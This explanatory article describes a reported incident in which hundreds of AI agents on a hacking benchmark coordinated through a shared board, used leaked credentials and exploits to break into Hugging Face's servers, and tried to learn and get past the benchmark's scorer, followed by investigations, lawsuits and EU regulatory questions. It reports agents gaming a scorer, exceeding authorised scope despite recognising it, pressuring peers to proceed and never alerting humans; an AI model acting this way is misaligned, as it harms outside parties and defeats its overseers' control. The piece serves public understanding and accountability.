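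The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal, then went ahead because nobody had answered. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one complained that another's programs were blocking its own on Hugging Face's servers. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one accepted a signature without checking it. Some posts on the board referred to teams, owners and deadlines, which made the agents sound better organised than METR found them to be.

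### Shared projects and tools

Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the correct answer to any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer, the program that marks the answers, would check whether they had used the intended flaw. Most of their joint work before the attack therefore went into getting a passing score for answers they already had.

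In one project, agents modified the target programs so that the impossible tasks became possible, though METR never saw them get the test to use the modified versions. In another, agents tried to find out how the scoring worked. An agent normally stops running once it has submitted its answer, so it can't observe what happens next. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the others after they themselves had stopped running.

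The agents shared tools as well as findings. METR identified 5,161 files on the board from the period it studied, mostly compressed archives, along with a few hundred separate pieces of program code. Typically, one agent posted a discovery, others tested it, and an agent might improve it or package it with instructions. Agents that arrived later could use the result without repeating the work.

According to OpenAI, the agents found previously unknown flaws during the attack and wrote exploits for them. One agent built a small program to send commands to the hacked servers and collect the results. Nobody had written a specification for any of these tools. As in the Zero Energy range, the agents built each one to meet a need that came up during the work. The tools are therefore better evidence that agents can decide what to build than that they can build something large.

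### The route to Hugging Face

No single agent seems to have set out to attack the company. The agent that started the board had noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that held records of another model's attempts at a similar test. It thought the records might be useful and asked whether anyone had a login. On 10 July, another agent took up the search, found working credentials that had leaked online, and posted them.

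At first, agents mostly tried to open accounts and request access to private datasets, and a few of the requests succeeded. Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials also found a flaw that exposed data from a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced the exploit and shared it. Hundreds of agents then left their other projects, and that afternoon one of them ran its own commands on a server. That agent became one of the main coordinators, and others specialised in different parts of the attack.

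OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for several internal services. They went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

About 700 agents took part, or 58 percent of all those that used the board, but many of the others had stopped running before the attack began. METR found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined.

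Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that something outside the agents' control ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July, and connected it to the intrusion a day later.

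### What a single agent probably could not have done

METR thinks that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones alone. The clearest examples involve experiments that could make an agent fail its own task. An agent can't learn from an experiment that ends its run, but others in its group can if they see the result. For these experiments, coordinators recruited agents that had little budget left or believed their own score was already lost, and sometimes pressed them hard to go ahead.

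It is less certain how much the group contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that by pooling their work, the agents achieved far more than any one of them might have alone. Yet its technical report attributes the main series of break-ins to a single instance of the research model. METR writes that different agents made the main discoveries and hundreds of others joined afterwards. On either account, a few agents took most of the decisive steps.

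The other agents may still have mattered. Agents used the board to share credentials and exploits with others that hadn't found them, and an idea that failed for one could work for another. But 700 agents also have far more computing time than one, and nobody has compared their results with those of a single agent given the same total computing time. METR adds that the agents never found a general way past the scorer in the period it studied, and that some of the coordination may have distracted them from finding one.

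### Two accounts of the motive

Early commentary, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, said the models had hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their own test. OpenAI's technical report similarly says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. It calls this reward hacking, which means getting a reward without doing the task as its designers intended.

METR concludes that the agents' main goal was to learn how the scorer worked. It had language models examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every reason each agent gave.

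| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting credentials or infrastructure that could be shared | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
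| Helping the other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. When the models had to pick the main reason, they chose the scorer for about 60 percent of agents and solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and agents that joined at other times may have had different reasons.

The two accounts overlap, because records of earlier attempts could show both how to solve a task and how the scorer had treated the answer. OpenAI's summary also says that many agents had found the correct flag days earlier but continued the attack because of what they thought the scorer would check. METR's account better explains why agents kept going when they already had an answer and were convinced that the task had no legitimate solution.

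The agents also didn't need to attack Hugging Face. They did it to get around a check on how they had obtained their flags, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. OpenAI reports that the attack did not improve their scores.

### What the investigators could examine

Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate covered a little over 90 percent of what the agents did on the board. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, and three people could not read them all in that time, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack.

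These agents made mistakes, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR saw no sign that they deliberately misled the investigators but could not rule this out. It also warns that they may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. The totals for agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come mostly from simple searches and counts, while the claims about motives depend much more on the model's judgment.

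OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some editing decisions.

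They could not query the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. Their remit did not cover how the model's behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI's account is the only one available.

### The agents knew that the attack was out of scope

One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found frequent remarks like this in a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, and found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. The sample is small for so many agents, but the findings differ clearly from Anthropic's incidents.

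Agents that recognised the limit rarely changed what they did. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. A third chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

The agents also enforced an ethical limit on one of their own while most of them were breaking into a company. That agent had found a way to send email from a hacked system and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. It asked the board first, and another agent vetoed the message as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). The first agent complied.

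The board could also push agents in the other direction. OpenAI describes one agent that had paused because it recognised that it should not harm outside systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Some agents seem to have treated the board as a substitute for the people who had set the test. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

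### Whose goal was it?

Of the five decisions that lead from an intention to an attack, people at OpenAI made only the first, and even that needs some qualification. They set the aim, which was to pass the test. They also assigned a target, but the agents replaced it with Hugging Face. The agents also worked out the plan, designed the tools and decided to use them on a live system.

The argument that the agents were still pursuing a human goal is that each step was a subgoal of passing the test. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked from other agents' records, some of which were on Hugging Face. The leading coordinator of the earlier projects sent agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the test's target programs. When they found none, it apparently lost interest in the attack. An agent whose goal was simply to hack Hugging Face would have had no reason to lose interest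 over this.

But an agent can choose a subgoal that the person would not accept. If the agent sorting holiday photos broke into a camera maker's servers to find out how its cameras store dates, the owner's request would explain why it looked for this information, but not why it treated a break-in as acceptable. OpenAI had also told the agents that only the specified flaw counted, so they were working against part of their task when they looked for another way to pass.

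Some evidence suggests that the agents' aim itself changed. OpenAI found agents that had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and information for the group. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Others accepted that they would probably fail their own tasks in order to help agents with different ones. Nobody had asked them to do this, and they did not need to do it to pass their own tests.

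Even so, these sacrifices are weak evidence that the agents had developed an independent goal. Many of the agents that gave up their runs thought they had little left to lose. One with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed. The habit of helping could also come from misapplied training in collaboration, and the agents were still trying to get the others a passing score on the same test.

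OpenAI's training may also explain the agents' willingness to cheat. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Such episodes became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The people who built the system that rewarded this behavior had not wanted to teach it. The agents chose the target in the sense that their outputs determined it, but they chose it partly because of decisions made at OpenAI.

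### The same kind of test with production settings

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the scaffolding and standing instructions of a commercial product. The technical report describes these as ChatGPT's settings in one place and Codex's in another. The Codex instructions tell the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

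This is encouraging for ordinary users because it suggests that much of the behaviour depended on how OpenAI had set up the test, and that fairly simple measures can suppress it. METR also thinks the filters on OpenAI's products would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack.

But OpenAI writes that the tendency "can" fall this much, which may describe the best result rather than the typical one. The effect on a group is also hard to predict from a rate for single agents. A hundredth of 700 agents is seven, and seven might never have found one another, but one agent was enough to start the board. The result also offers little protection against an operator who runs a model without these settings, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

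### Who answers for an attack that nobody ordered

On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court. The group's central argument is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

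The suit relies on a state law that took effect in January. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that under this law, a company that developed or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule makes sense, because otherwise a developer could reduce its liability by supervising its agents less. It also means the court may not have to decide whose goal the attack served.

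Another obstacle is that California's hacking law applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, makes a similar point about hacking law in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, noting that OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. The rule about autonomy prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it doesn't by itself prove that anyone at the company knew what the agents were doing. The rule also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which may be a problem for a nonprofit whose own systems the agents did not hack.

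Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the nonprofit's answer, which is that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. OpenAI's own report gives this some support. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted the tests on 7 July, a day before the new board appeared.

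OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not understand the significance of the messages. The warnings are good evidence that the company could have prevented the attack, but much weaker evidence that anyone knew the agents would attack another company, let alone Hugging Face. A court could treat the difference between a preventable attack and a foreseen one as decisive.

California brought its own case in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, quotes OpenAI's objection that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI". The objection has some basis, because models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had also entered real companies' systems during tests. But none of those incidents involved hundreds of agents working together, and other companies' failures don't settle whether OpenAI was careless.

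Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation meet at least part of the first request.

### The argument over the EU's research exemption

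Under the EU's AI Act, companies that develop the most powerful models must assess and limit the risks those models pose. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

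The Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson has publicly confirmed only that the Commission sent the requests and is assessing the replies.

The Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't cover the incidents, because both companies were testing models at the time. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Developers need to study dangerous abilities before they release a model, so an exemption is easy to justify while the research stays inside the laboratory. It becomes harder to justify once the research damages someone outside, which is most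 likely during tests with the safeguards off.

The two models may also raise different legal questions. GPT-5.6 Sol is a commercial product, so OpenAI might find it harder to argue that everything the model did in the test was only research. OpenAI never meant to sell the internal model, which did most of the damage. If the exemption covers such models completely, the law would apply less to the internal model than to GPT-5.6 Sol.
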